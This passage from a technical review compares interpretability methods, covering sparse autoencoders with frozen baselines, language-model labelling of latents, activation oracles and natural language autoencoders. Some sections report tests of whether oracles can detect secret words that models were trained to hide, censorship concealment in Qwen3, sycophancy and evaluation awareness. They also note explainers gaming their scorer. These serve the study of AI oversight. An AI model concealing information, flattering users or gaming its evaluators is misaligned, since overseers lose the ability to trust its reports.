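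The results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, were:

| Version | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

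The abstract gives interpretability scores of 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Results were similar for JumpReLU SAEs, a deeper layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, although the gap in fraction of variance explained was larger on Llama (0.70 for the soft-frozen version and 0.81 for the fully trained one).

The February 2026 version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract on the paper's ICML page concludes only that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The results support this more cautious conclusion much better.

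### How much of the result is due to learning?

The paper's headline comparison uses the best restricted version for each test, so the 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 on causal editing from the soft-frozen one. No single restricted version in the table matches full training on every measure. Across all layers and models, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on FVE, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well, because each version had only three runs.

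The restricted SAEs also learn a great deal. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the interpretability and probing tests depend only on when it is active. An SAE with random directions can therefore do well on both if its trained encoder has learned what each latent should respond to. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, and it had the lowest score in the table for one-latent probing.

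The soft-frozen directions are not entirely random, because training can still turn them partway towards features. Korznikov and colleagues infer that these latents can't align with features, because they calculate that a feature with an arbitrary direction has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. The SAEs seem to have learned within this limit. When directions drawn evenly from the whole space couldn't move at all, FVE was 0.43 and the causal editing score was 0.56. Letting them turn by up to 37 degrees raised these to 0.79 and 0.73. One-latent probing scores hardly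 changed, which suggests that probing is a weak test of the directions.

Some of the tests are also not sensitive enough to detect differences between SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the same tests on one unchanged SAE and found that two single scores on one-latent probing must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The difference between full training and the frozen decoder was only 0.029. On artificial data, probing with 16 latents gave accuracies above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although some matched the true directions much better than others. On Llama-3-8B, one of the restricted SAEs failed completely, with an FVE of zero and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing leaves the other facts intact, which is probably enough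 to get about half the maximum score.

Other controls give clearer evidence of learning. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials, compared trained latents with ordinary neurons and with random directions that had no trained encoder. It scored each one on passages written to fit a different latent's name, where a latent with a specific meaning should score low. The SAE's latents scored 2–4%, while random directions and ordinary neurons scored 36–66% because they are active on almost any text. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. Many latents reappeared across seeds in the SAEs for the real model, but few did in those for the random copy. Yet latents from the random copy could get high interpretability scores, so a plausible description of a latent is poor evidence that the target model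 has learned anything corresponding to it.

On the most pessimistic reading, the learned directions add little, and an SAE's results come mostly from the encoder, the form of the equations and the number of latents. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance, and size had already mattered a lot in Coates and colleagues' image dictionaries. If this reading is right, it would count against SAEs, but it wouldn't make them hand-engineered in the way that HOG was, because a random direction contains nobody's knowledge of language.

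The comparison may also have been made too early in training to be fair to the learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues saw one SAE's FVE reach 0.80 in the first 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved, and it eventually reached 0.86. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that when computation is limited, reconstruction can look finished while directions from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones. The SAEs in the frozen-baseline study trained on 500 million tokens, one-eightieth of what OpenAI used for its GPT-4 SAE. More training could improve learned directions but not those of a frozen decoder, so repeating the comparison at several training lengths would help to distinguish weak learning from unfinished learning.

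## Labelling dictionary features with language models

Training an SAE produces latents without labels. There can be millions of them, far too many for people to label by reading the texts on which each one is active, so researchers usually have another language model, called the explainer, write the labels.

### From active texts to a sentence

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source labelling pipeline that several later studies use. The pipeline first runs the target model and the SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent is active. This step excludes latents that are never active in the sample, which were about 15% of the 131,000 latents in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

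For each remaining latent, the program picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the active tokens and lists how strongly the latent responded to each. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives these passages with instructions to write a short description of the pattern. The prompt includes an example in which the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

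The explainer receives only text and activation strengths, not the activation vectors or the latent's direction. Identifying what the passages have in common is an ordinary reading task, so a general-purpose model can do it without further training.

### Scoring the sentence

A plausible label can still be wrong, so a language model, the scorer, tests it. In detection, the method used in Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability test, the scorer uses the label to predict which new passages activate the latent. The label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

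EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test has ten passages. The latent is active on five of them, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop". Of the other five, two contain "stop" in a different setting, such as "bus stop", and three don't contain it. If the scorer applies each label perfectly, the results are:

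| Label | Passages picked | Correctly picked | Active passages missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 7 | 5 | 0 | 8/10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8/10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10/10 |

The first label is too broad and the second too narrow, but they get the same score. If the five inactive passages were random web text, probably none would contain "stop", and the broad label would score 10 out of 10, as high as the correct one. Inactive passages are usually chosen at random. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random sample seldom includes the similar but inactive passages that would show a label is too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite work in which a significant fraction of labels couldn't be used to distinguish a latent from others with similar directions.

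Another test, fuzzing, marks certain tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. One latent was active on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed", and its label described verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection because the label was too vague about which passages containing such verbs would activate the latent.

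### From GPT-4 to trained explainers

The method began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the labels and scored them by simulation. A model uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The team, which worked at OpenAI, released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They reported that more capable models wrote higher-scoring labels, but that even GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones.

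*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes a stricter test of the same labels. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal influence on the concepts their labels named. Polysemanticity was probably part of the problem, because it makes a neuron hard to describe in one short sentence. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons.

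Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to process every token separately. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the remaining cost comes from checking the labels. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million labels at $200, but their figures imply that testing them all by detection, on 100 passages each, would cost about $5,900. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline to label 540 latents, and spent $5 on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them.

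The scores can also be used to train the labelling model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated several candidate labels for each neuron from different sets of passages, scored them, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the best ones. They used this model to label every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its labels were about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. Steinhardt, a co-author, reports that it outperformed GPT-4, which he thinks is probably about ten times larger.

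Steinhardt counts feature description among the tasks that can turn large amounts of computation into better oversight of AI, "in line with the bitter lesson". A good description is hard to find but easy to check against the real activity of the latent or neuron, so researchers can generate training data without human labels. He concedes that a trained explainer can raise its score by writing in a way that suits the simulator, and that this is probably happening. The higher-scoring labels also looked better, however, when his team checked some by hand. Choi and colleagues worked on neurons, but the same training should work for SAE latents, since it needs only texts and activation strengths. The labelling half of the SAE pipeline therefore fits the bitter lesson by the standard of Steinhardt, who also invokes it for verbalizers.

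### A decoder in two stages

Together, an SAE and an explainer turn an activation into text, as a verbalizer does. The SAE's encoder picks out a few dozen active latents, and a program looks up the labels the explainer wrote for them. Both the SAE and the explainer are learned, but designers train them separately and for different purposes. The SAE learns to reconstruct activations from a few latents, while the explainer learns to write text or, in Choi and colleagues' version, to write labels that predict the latents' activity.

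Labelling loses information because the explainer writes one label per latent, not one per activation, so the label can't adapt to the text in which the latent activates. One latent that Paulo and colleagues examined responded to buffers and cushions, but also to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. Its best label mentioned all of these, so a user studying a sentence about the television series would also read about buffers and cushions.

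A label also doesn't change with how strongly the latent activates. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the same latent, four very strongly and one very weakly. The model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For many latents, then, the same label seems to cover noticeably different text at weak and strong activation.

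The SAE also gets no training signal about whether anyone can describe its latents, since training ends before the explainer writes its first label. A latent that improves the reconstruction lowers the loss by the same amount whether it responds to American football positions or to a pattern that no sentence describes. If the labels are bad, researchers can improve the prompt or the explainer, but the labelling process doesn't correct the encoder or the directions. Similarly, classification errors didn't correct the HOG descriptors used by the winner of the 2010 ImageNet contest.

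An earlier experiment by Paulo and Belrose gives some idea of how much the two stages lose together. While the target model was running, they replaced the SAE's latent activations with ones a language model had predicted from the labels. If the labels had captured what the latents do, the target model would have performed almost as well as before, but Paulo and Belrose describe the results as mostly negative.

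Designers can avoid a separate labelling step by training one model to go straight from activations to text. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models fine-tuned to describe their own features did this much better than a method that relied on the most similar SAE latents. But a separate label applies to every text, so a scorer can test it on many new passages, while a description of a single activation has to be checked some other way.

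### Choices that shape a label

A language model writes the labels, but the pipeline's designers influence them, especially by choosing which passages the model is given. When the explainer was given only the passages that activated the "buffer" latent most strongly, its label described things that separate or protect, and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When it was given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it added "buff" and "Buffy" to the label, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

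For another latent, the strongest passages led to a better label, about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Wider samples did better on average, but this depends partly on the test passages, which Paulo and colleagues also drew from the whole range of strengths. They note that the advantage would disappear in a test that used only the strongest passages.

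The designers also decide how long a label should be. Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer for a "short and concise" label and forbid lists of possible interpretations, which makes it harder to describe a latent with two unrelated triggers. They believe that shorter labels are generally more useful, although none of their scores accounts for length. They also expect the 32-token passages to produce poor labels for latents that depend on longer stretches of text. Two other choices barely affected the median fuzzing score, which stayed at 0.76 when the explainer reasoned step by step before answering and fell only to 0.75 when it didn't see the activation strengths.

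A larger assumption is that the texts that activate a latent are enough to explain it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma that made the model produce words related to reputation, but they saw no simple pattern in the texts that activated it. EleutherAI describes another latent that was active on an apparently random mix of function words and punctuation. When the explainer was also given the words that the latent made more likely, such as "her" and "she", it changed its label to include female pronouns. So a latent with a clear role may still get a low score because the explainer was given the wrong evidence.

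These decisions are much like the choice of sparsity or width in an SAE. They restrict the form of the answer but don't give the explainer a list of concepts to choose from. The explainer, like a verbalizer, gets its concepts from human writing.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the SAE at random values. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the target model instead. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained model with the same model before training and with two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these two versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token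 at the model's input. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

They trained TopK SAEs on each version and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 latents per SAE. Their measure was the AUROC for fuzzing, which is the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The paper also gives individual scores for two randomly chosen latents per layer. For the ten latents from layers 0 to 16, they work out as follows:

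| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.62–0.97 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.46–0.57 |

Ten latents are too few to estimate the gap between the first two rows, but they show how high a label can score on a network whose layers have learned nothing. One latent from the randomized model was active on the word "record", and its label, which explained the uses of that word, scored 0.97. A random network still receives the same vector whenever the same word occurs, and it passes on a scrambled but consistent version. An SAE can find that pattern, and an explainer can describe it. In the control, a word has no consistent vector, so the SAE has no such pattern to find.

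Heap and colleagues did find that latents in deeper layers of the trained model responded to a wider variety of tokens, which didn't happen in the randomized models. The trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. The overlap in scores was weaker in the smallest models, and the study covers only one model family. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average labelling scores can't show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

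The scores still distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for trained SAEs on a trained model, compared with 0.55 for an SAE with random weights and 0.51 for random labels. A high score is evidence that a label predicts when a latent is active, but not that the target model uses the pattern for anything. Training explainers on this score, as Choi and colleagues did, should therefore give more accurate labels but won't show which latents matter.

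### Judging latents without labels

If a latent gets a low score, the problem may be the latent, the explainer or the scorer. Paulo and Belrose remove the explainer. They call a latent interpretable if a person can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if no one can put the difference into words. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out.

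Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs trained on the very small open model SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and 78% of the time when the other four passages were among those that activated the latent most strongly. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the human judges did, with a correlation of 0.83, so a language model can run the test on a large scale. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, in which a small model converts passages into vectors and checks whether those that activate a latent lie close together. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ones, but only after they fine-tuned the small model for the task.

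Dropping the labels removes several of the designer's choices, but it may not change the ranking of latents much. In the same comparison, fuzzing, which needs labels, correlated with the human scores at 0.77, about the same as the methods without labels. Detection had a much lower correlation, 0.48. The explainer may therefore distort fuzzing scores less than feared.

Intruder detection probably wouldn't solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found, though Paulo and Belrose didn't test it on randomized models. If a latent in a random network responds only to the word "record", four passages will have that word marked and the fifth won't, so almost anyone could find the intruder.

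## What designers build into question-answering verbalizers

Designers of a question-answering verbalizer, unlike those of an SAE, have to state what activations mean many thousands of times before training starts, because each training example consists of activations, a question about them and the correct answer. Nobody can look up that answer inside the target model, so the designers have to get it from somewhere else.

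### LatentQA

The simplest verbalizers involve no training. Patchscopes, for example, inserts an activation into an unmodified copy of the target model and lets the copy continue the text. This is often unreliable, because activations from the middle of a network are quite different from the word embeddings the copy normally receives. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned the copy to deal with the difference.

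The designers put the information in the text themselves so that they could be sure of the answers. One of their examples starts with an instruction, "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary message, "What color is the sky?", and the reply "It be blue, matey". A program saves the target model's activations on this text, and the verbalizer learns to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". The designers take this answer from the instruction and don't check it against the activations.

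Pan and colleagues wrote an initial list of instructions by hand, then had OpenAI's o1-preview add thousands more, turn each into a short dialogue, and write questions and answers about it, for a total of 16,732 examples. They also had o1-preview write the assistant's replies because it followed the instructions more faithfully than the target model did. Some training activations therefore come from the target model reading replies it might never have written.

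Pan and colleagues' early verbalizers often failed to generalize, partly because a verbalizer could read the words of the instruction directly from the activations on those words. The team therefore sometimes withheld these activations and supplied only those from the message that followed. The later activations still contain traces of the instruction because a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

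### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues built activation oracles on the same plan, with more kinds of training task. Suppose a user wants to know whether a target model represents a film review as positive:

1. The target model reads the review, and a program saves its activations at three tokens in layer 18.
2. The program writes a prompt for the oracle: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The three question marks after the layer number are placeholders.
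3. As the oracle processes the prompt, the program adds one saved activation at each placeholder, in layer 1 of the oracle.
4. The oracle writes its answer, one token at a time.

The program adds the activations using the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the program shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it, which gives (3, 9). If v were (0, 2), the result would be the same. The formula lets the oracle accept vectors from any layer without separate calibration, but it discards the length of the activation. An SAE can't ignore length in this way, since it has to reconstruct the whole vector.

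For the open models, the oracle is the target model plus a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Switching the adapter off leaves the target model, which produces the activations. Training switches the adapter on and uses backpropagation to adjust only its weights, making the correct answer more probable.

The original oracles trained on a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the target model reads | Question | Correct answer |
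|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | A conversation in which a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) sets the assistant's manner | "What is the assistant's tone?" | "Formal and professional" |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | "They played soccer yesterday" | "Is this statement in the present tense?" | No |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Part of a web page or a chatbot conversation | Which tokens come just before (or just after) this point? | The actual tokens |

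The system-prompt questions come from Pan and colleagues' dataset, and the classification labels come from seven existing datasets. Context prediction needs no labels because the answer is already in the text, so designers can make as many examples as they like.

### What training fits and what people choose

Everything that training fits is in the adapter. The designers' choices make a longer list:

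| What the designers fix | Setting in the original oracles | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A copy of the target model | The oracle inherits the target model's knowledge of the world |
| Layers to read from | 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model | At 75%, oracles recovered fewer secrets than at 50% |
| Layer to insert into | Layer 1 | On Llama-3.3-70B, inserting at layer 0 lowered scores by 1–11% |
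| Injection formula | Addition, with lengths matched | Replacing the placeholder's activation in layer 1 had made activation lengths grow 100,000-fold in training |
| Tokens to read from | One token or a run of tokens, at varying positions | Always using the same position gave brittle generalization |
| Task mix | 6% system-prompt questions, 34% classification, 60% context prediction | The team used its first mix and did not tune it much |
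| Question wording | About 20 paraphrases of each yes/no question, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The oracle learns each question in many forms |
| Source of answers | Dataset labels, the surrounding text, or a language model that had seen the system prompt | No answer comes from examining the activation |

This list is at least as long as the one for SAEs, but training can compensate for many of the choices on it. Pan and colleagues inserted layer 15 activations at layer 0, which doesn't normally receive such activations, and argued that this is harmless because the verbalizer learns to handle the shift. Training an SAE can't remove the constraint of its linear decoder. Designers influence a verbalizer most through the questions and answers they train it on.

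Users also choose which activations to give an oracle and how to word the question. On the secret-word test, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two questions by hand for each secret-keeping test and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the two options reversed and averaged the results, in case the oracle favoured whichever option came last. These adjustments are made for particular tasks, though they are small compared with the multi-step pipelines that oracles replaced.

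### Answers that come from the text

One classification example pairs the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy" with the question "Is this statement true?" and the answer "No". The label is based on geography, so if a target model wrongly represented the statement as true, training would penalize an oracle for accurately reporting the mistake. Similarly, in the pirate example, the label would still be "Like a pirate" if the target model ignored the instruction.

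Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer may hallucinate, because "we have no ground truth for latents" (activations). They take some reassurance from its success on questions with known answers. They also adjusted the target model's weights until the verbalizer gave a chosen answer, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to something real in the activations. But it doesn't show that the verbalizer is accurate on questions unlike those with known answers, which are the questions users most need it for.

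In practice, then, designers decide what counts as the content of an activation. They choose which properties of a text to ask about, and the oracle gains nothing by reporting any others. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, showed how much this can matter. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five different secret words, and then trained oracles on activations from these models. One would expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". It was especially bad. For models trained to give hints, and on nothing but the game, results were as follows:

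| Oracle's training activations came from | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The gaps were smaller for models trained to refuse outright. Simple classifiers could still detect the secret word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the information reached the oracle but not its answer. A plausible explanation is that the word left a trace in every training activation but hardly any training answer mentioned it, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that an oracle learns its own policy about what to report, which in this case nobody designed.

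### Vague answers and text inversion

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the most detailed tests of where oracles fail, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), the blog post on which the conference paper with nearly the same title is based. They asked the Qwen3 oracles 77 questions about 33 pieces of the model's written reasoning in mathematics, physics and logic, and a language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic.

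The training data probably explains much of this. Pan and colleagues prompted o1-preview to write "generic" questions and gave it sample answers to imitate. One set of five sample answers is about an assistant instructed to make the user reflect on mortality, but none of them mentions death. A typical one is that the assistant uses "a calm, guiding approach that invites the user to think more deeply". Other samples were more specific, but training on answers like this one teaches an oracle to be vague.

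Text inversion is a more serious problem. An oracle can often answer a question about an activation by recovering the nearby text and reasoning from that. If the text before a token mentions modular arithmetic, and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered words the user could have read without it. Context prediction, which makes up 60% of the training examples, rewards recovering nearby text.

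*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) had already raised this concern about earlier verbalizers. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations, then had a language model answer the questions from that text alone. With a single activation, this method matched Patchscopes on half the tasks, and the input text could partly explain the results on the other half.

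Jakkli and colleagues designed several tests in which nearby text doesn't help. In one, the target model received either a complete problem, such as one about a pool 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, or a version without the dimensions it needed. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning on both versions, so the tokens were identical but the activations came from different situations. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 pairs. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of cases where nothing was.

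In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model started writing the answer. It kept predicting the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. This may be partly because the target model hadn't yet computed the answer, in which case no method could have read it from the activations.

Oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points. They also gave a language model only the tokens that the oracle's activations came from, and it got none of 181 cases right. It got 51 right when it was also given the user's original prompt. The oracle beat both baselines,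 so it was getting some information from the activations.

Jakkli and colleagues edited the model's earlier reasoning so that it backtracked for a different reason, but kept the tokens at the turning point the same. In one case, they replaced an algebraic check that 17 × 23 = 391 with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the turning point. In 15 edited examples, every correct change in the oracle's answers repeated a keyword from just before that point. This is strong evidence of text inversion in these cases, though 15 examples is a small sample.

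Text inversion can't explain everything oracles do. In the secret-word tests, the word appears nowhere in the text, but an oracle still sometimes finds it. Jakkli and colleagues also pushed a model's activations slightly towards pirate speech, and the oracle detected the change while the model's output still looked normal.

### The oracle's own knowledge

An oracle can also answer using facts learned in its original training instead of the activations it receives. Jakkli and colleagues used an oracle to test whether Qwen3, a Chinese model, was concealing information about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle described what Qwen3 was concealing, but it is a version of Qwen3 and had learned the same facts in its original training. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 that read only the transcript did about as well. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations,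 which suggests that training it to answer questions had weakened its censorship.

This problem arises when the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. The copy is well suited to interpreting the target's activations, but it also shares the target's knowledge, so a correct answer could come from either the activations or that shared knowledge.

### Repairing the training data

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, describes the limitations as apparently fixable. Bauer and colleagues tried to fix them with four changes.

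Bauer and colleagues made the largest gain by replacing Pan and colleagues' questions. For the new dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle has to answer from activations on the first part. Bauer and colleagues instruct Claude to write a question that is hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They call these requirements targetedness and solvability.

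For context prediction, they replaced web text with reasoning written by the target model. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, about 60–70% of the way through the model, instead of one layer at a time. Finally, they doubled the injection strength. In the earlier example, the doubled injection would turn (3, 4) into (3, 14).

To measure the results, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests adjusted for chance. Several come from Jakkli and colleagues' study, and one checks whether an oracle's answer changes when identical tokens come from different contexts. The original recipe scored 0.244, and all four changes together raised this to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, and switching to the target model's own text alone raised it to 0.274. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucination seemed to get worse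 at first, which they attributed to the oracle making more specific claims that could be false. The score for avoiding hallucination then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

The progress is real but uneven. Bauer and colleagues designed both the repairs and the benchmark, partly around the same complaints, so gains on other tasks could be smaller. They also warn that the language models grading the answers are unreliable. In an early run, they trained a model that received the preceding text but no activations, and it did about as well as an oracle. They don't regard that run as strong evidence, but repeating it carefully would show how much the activations contribute.

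Some of the earlier failures were also less clear than they seemed. In tests for sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user, Qwen3 oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. Bauer and colleagues measured the original oracle's yes-or-no accuracy at 0.50, no better than guessing. But when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", it ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. The bias toward "No" can't fully account for the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same measure and got 0.60, though with only 20 prompts.

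### Hand-tuning or ordinary data work?

On one reading, these repairs are the kind of work Sutton warns against in his bitter lesson. People noticed particular failures, formed theories about the causes and built those theories into the system. Bauer and colleagues looked at later layers because they believed most features are found there. The solvability requirement goes further, since it depends on a judgement about what activations contain, which an oracle is supposed to find out. A language model makes that judgement for each question, but people wrote its instructions. Rogers's comparison between selecting data to suit benchmarks and writing rules by hand seems apt here.

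The repairs also look more like handwork because a more general method didn't work well. Bauer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the oracle generates answers and training favours those with high scores. The results improved on some tests and got worse on others. The main obstacle was that a language model couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Without reliable scores, designers have to use their own judgement about what to train on.

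On the other reading, this is ordinary data work, which every learned system needs. Nobody wrote a rule for detecting backtracking or sycophancy, and the same oracle answers questions about both. Designers make these changes once, not for each new question. Because a language model writes the training questions, more computation can produce more of them. Choosing a layer by trying several is a simple search. Another remedy uses only computation. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. This kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were correct, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Krizhevsky and colleagues also chose to add mirrored photographs to their training data, and few people would call their network hand-engineered because of that.

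The second reading fits most of the changes better, including the choice of layers and the stronger injection, which are routine settings that gave small gains. The solvability requirement is harder to classify. Like an SAE's sparsity assumption, it is a general hypothesis about what activations contain, and designers adopt it before training. Bauer and colleagues trained every version in their comparison on the same 50 million tokens, so it is unknown whether the requirement will keep helping with more training.

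## Methods that combine both approaches

SAEs and activation oracles differ in both their training objective and the form of their descriptions. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations from a sparse code, while an oracle learns to answer questions about them in text. When one outperforms the other, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. Three other methods mix these properties, so they are useful test cases for any proposed distinction between hand-engineered and learned interpretability.

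| Form of the description | Trained to rebuild activations | Trained to predict answers, text or model output |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE; predictive concept decoder, which also answers questions in text |
| Text | Natural language autoencoder | Activation oracle |

### Rebuilding an activation from words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the target model. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, each training example goes through four steps:

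1. The target model reads a text, and a program saves the activation h at one token and one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with h in place of one word's embedding, and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs a vector R(z).
4. The program measures the squared distance between h and R(z).

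The loss is very similar to an SAE's:

NLA: L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

SAE: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

SAEs and NLAs are both trained to reconstruct the original vector without labels. They differ in the bottleneck, the restricted form the information has to pass through. An SAE's bottleneck is a list of latents with a penalty on their strengths, and an NLA's is a text of fewer than 500 tokens. Like an oracle, an NLA does not use the activation vector's length (its norm).

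The reconstructor in an NLA learns by regression, with backpropagation adjusting its weights to move its output towards h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because it chooses whole words, which can't be shifted slightly to reduce the error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with below-average error more probable. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so the last description becomes more likely and the first less likely.

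The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content, just as an SAE's loss doesn't require its latents to be interpretable.

### Where the readable English comes from

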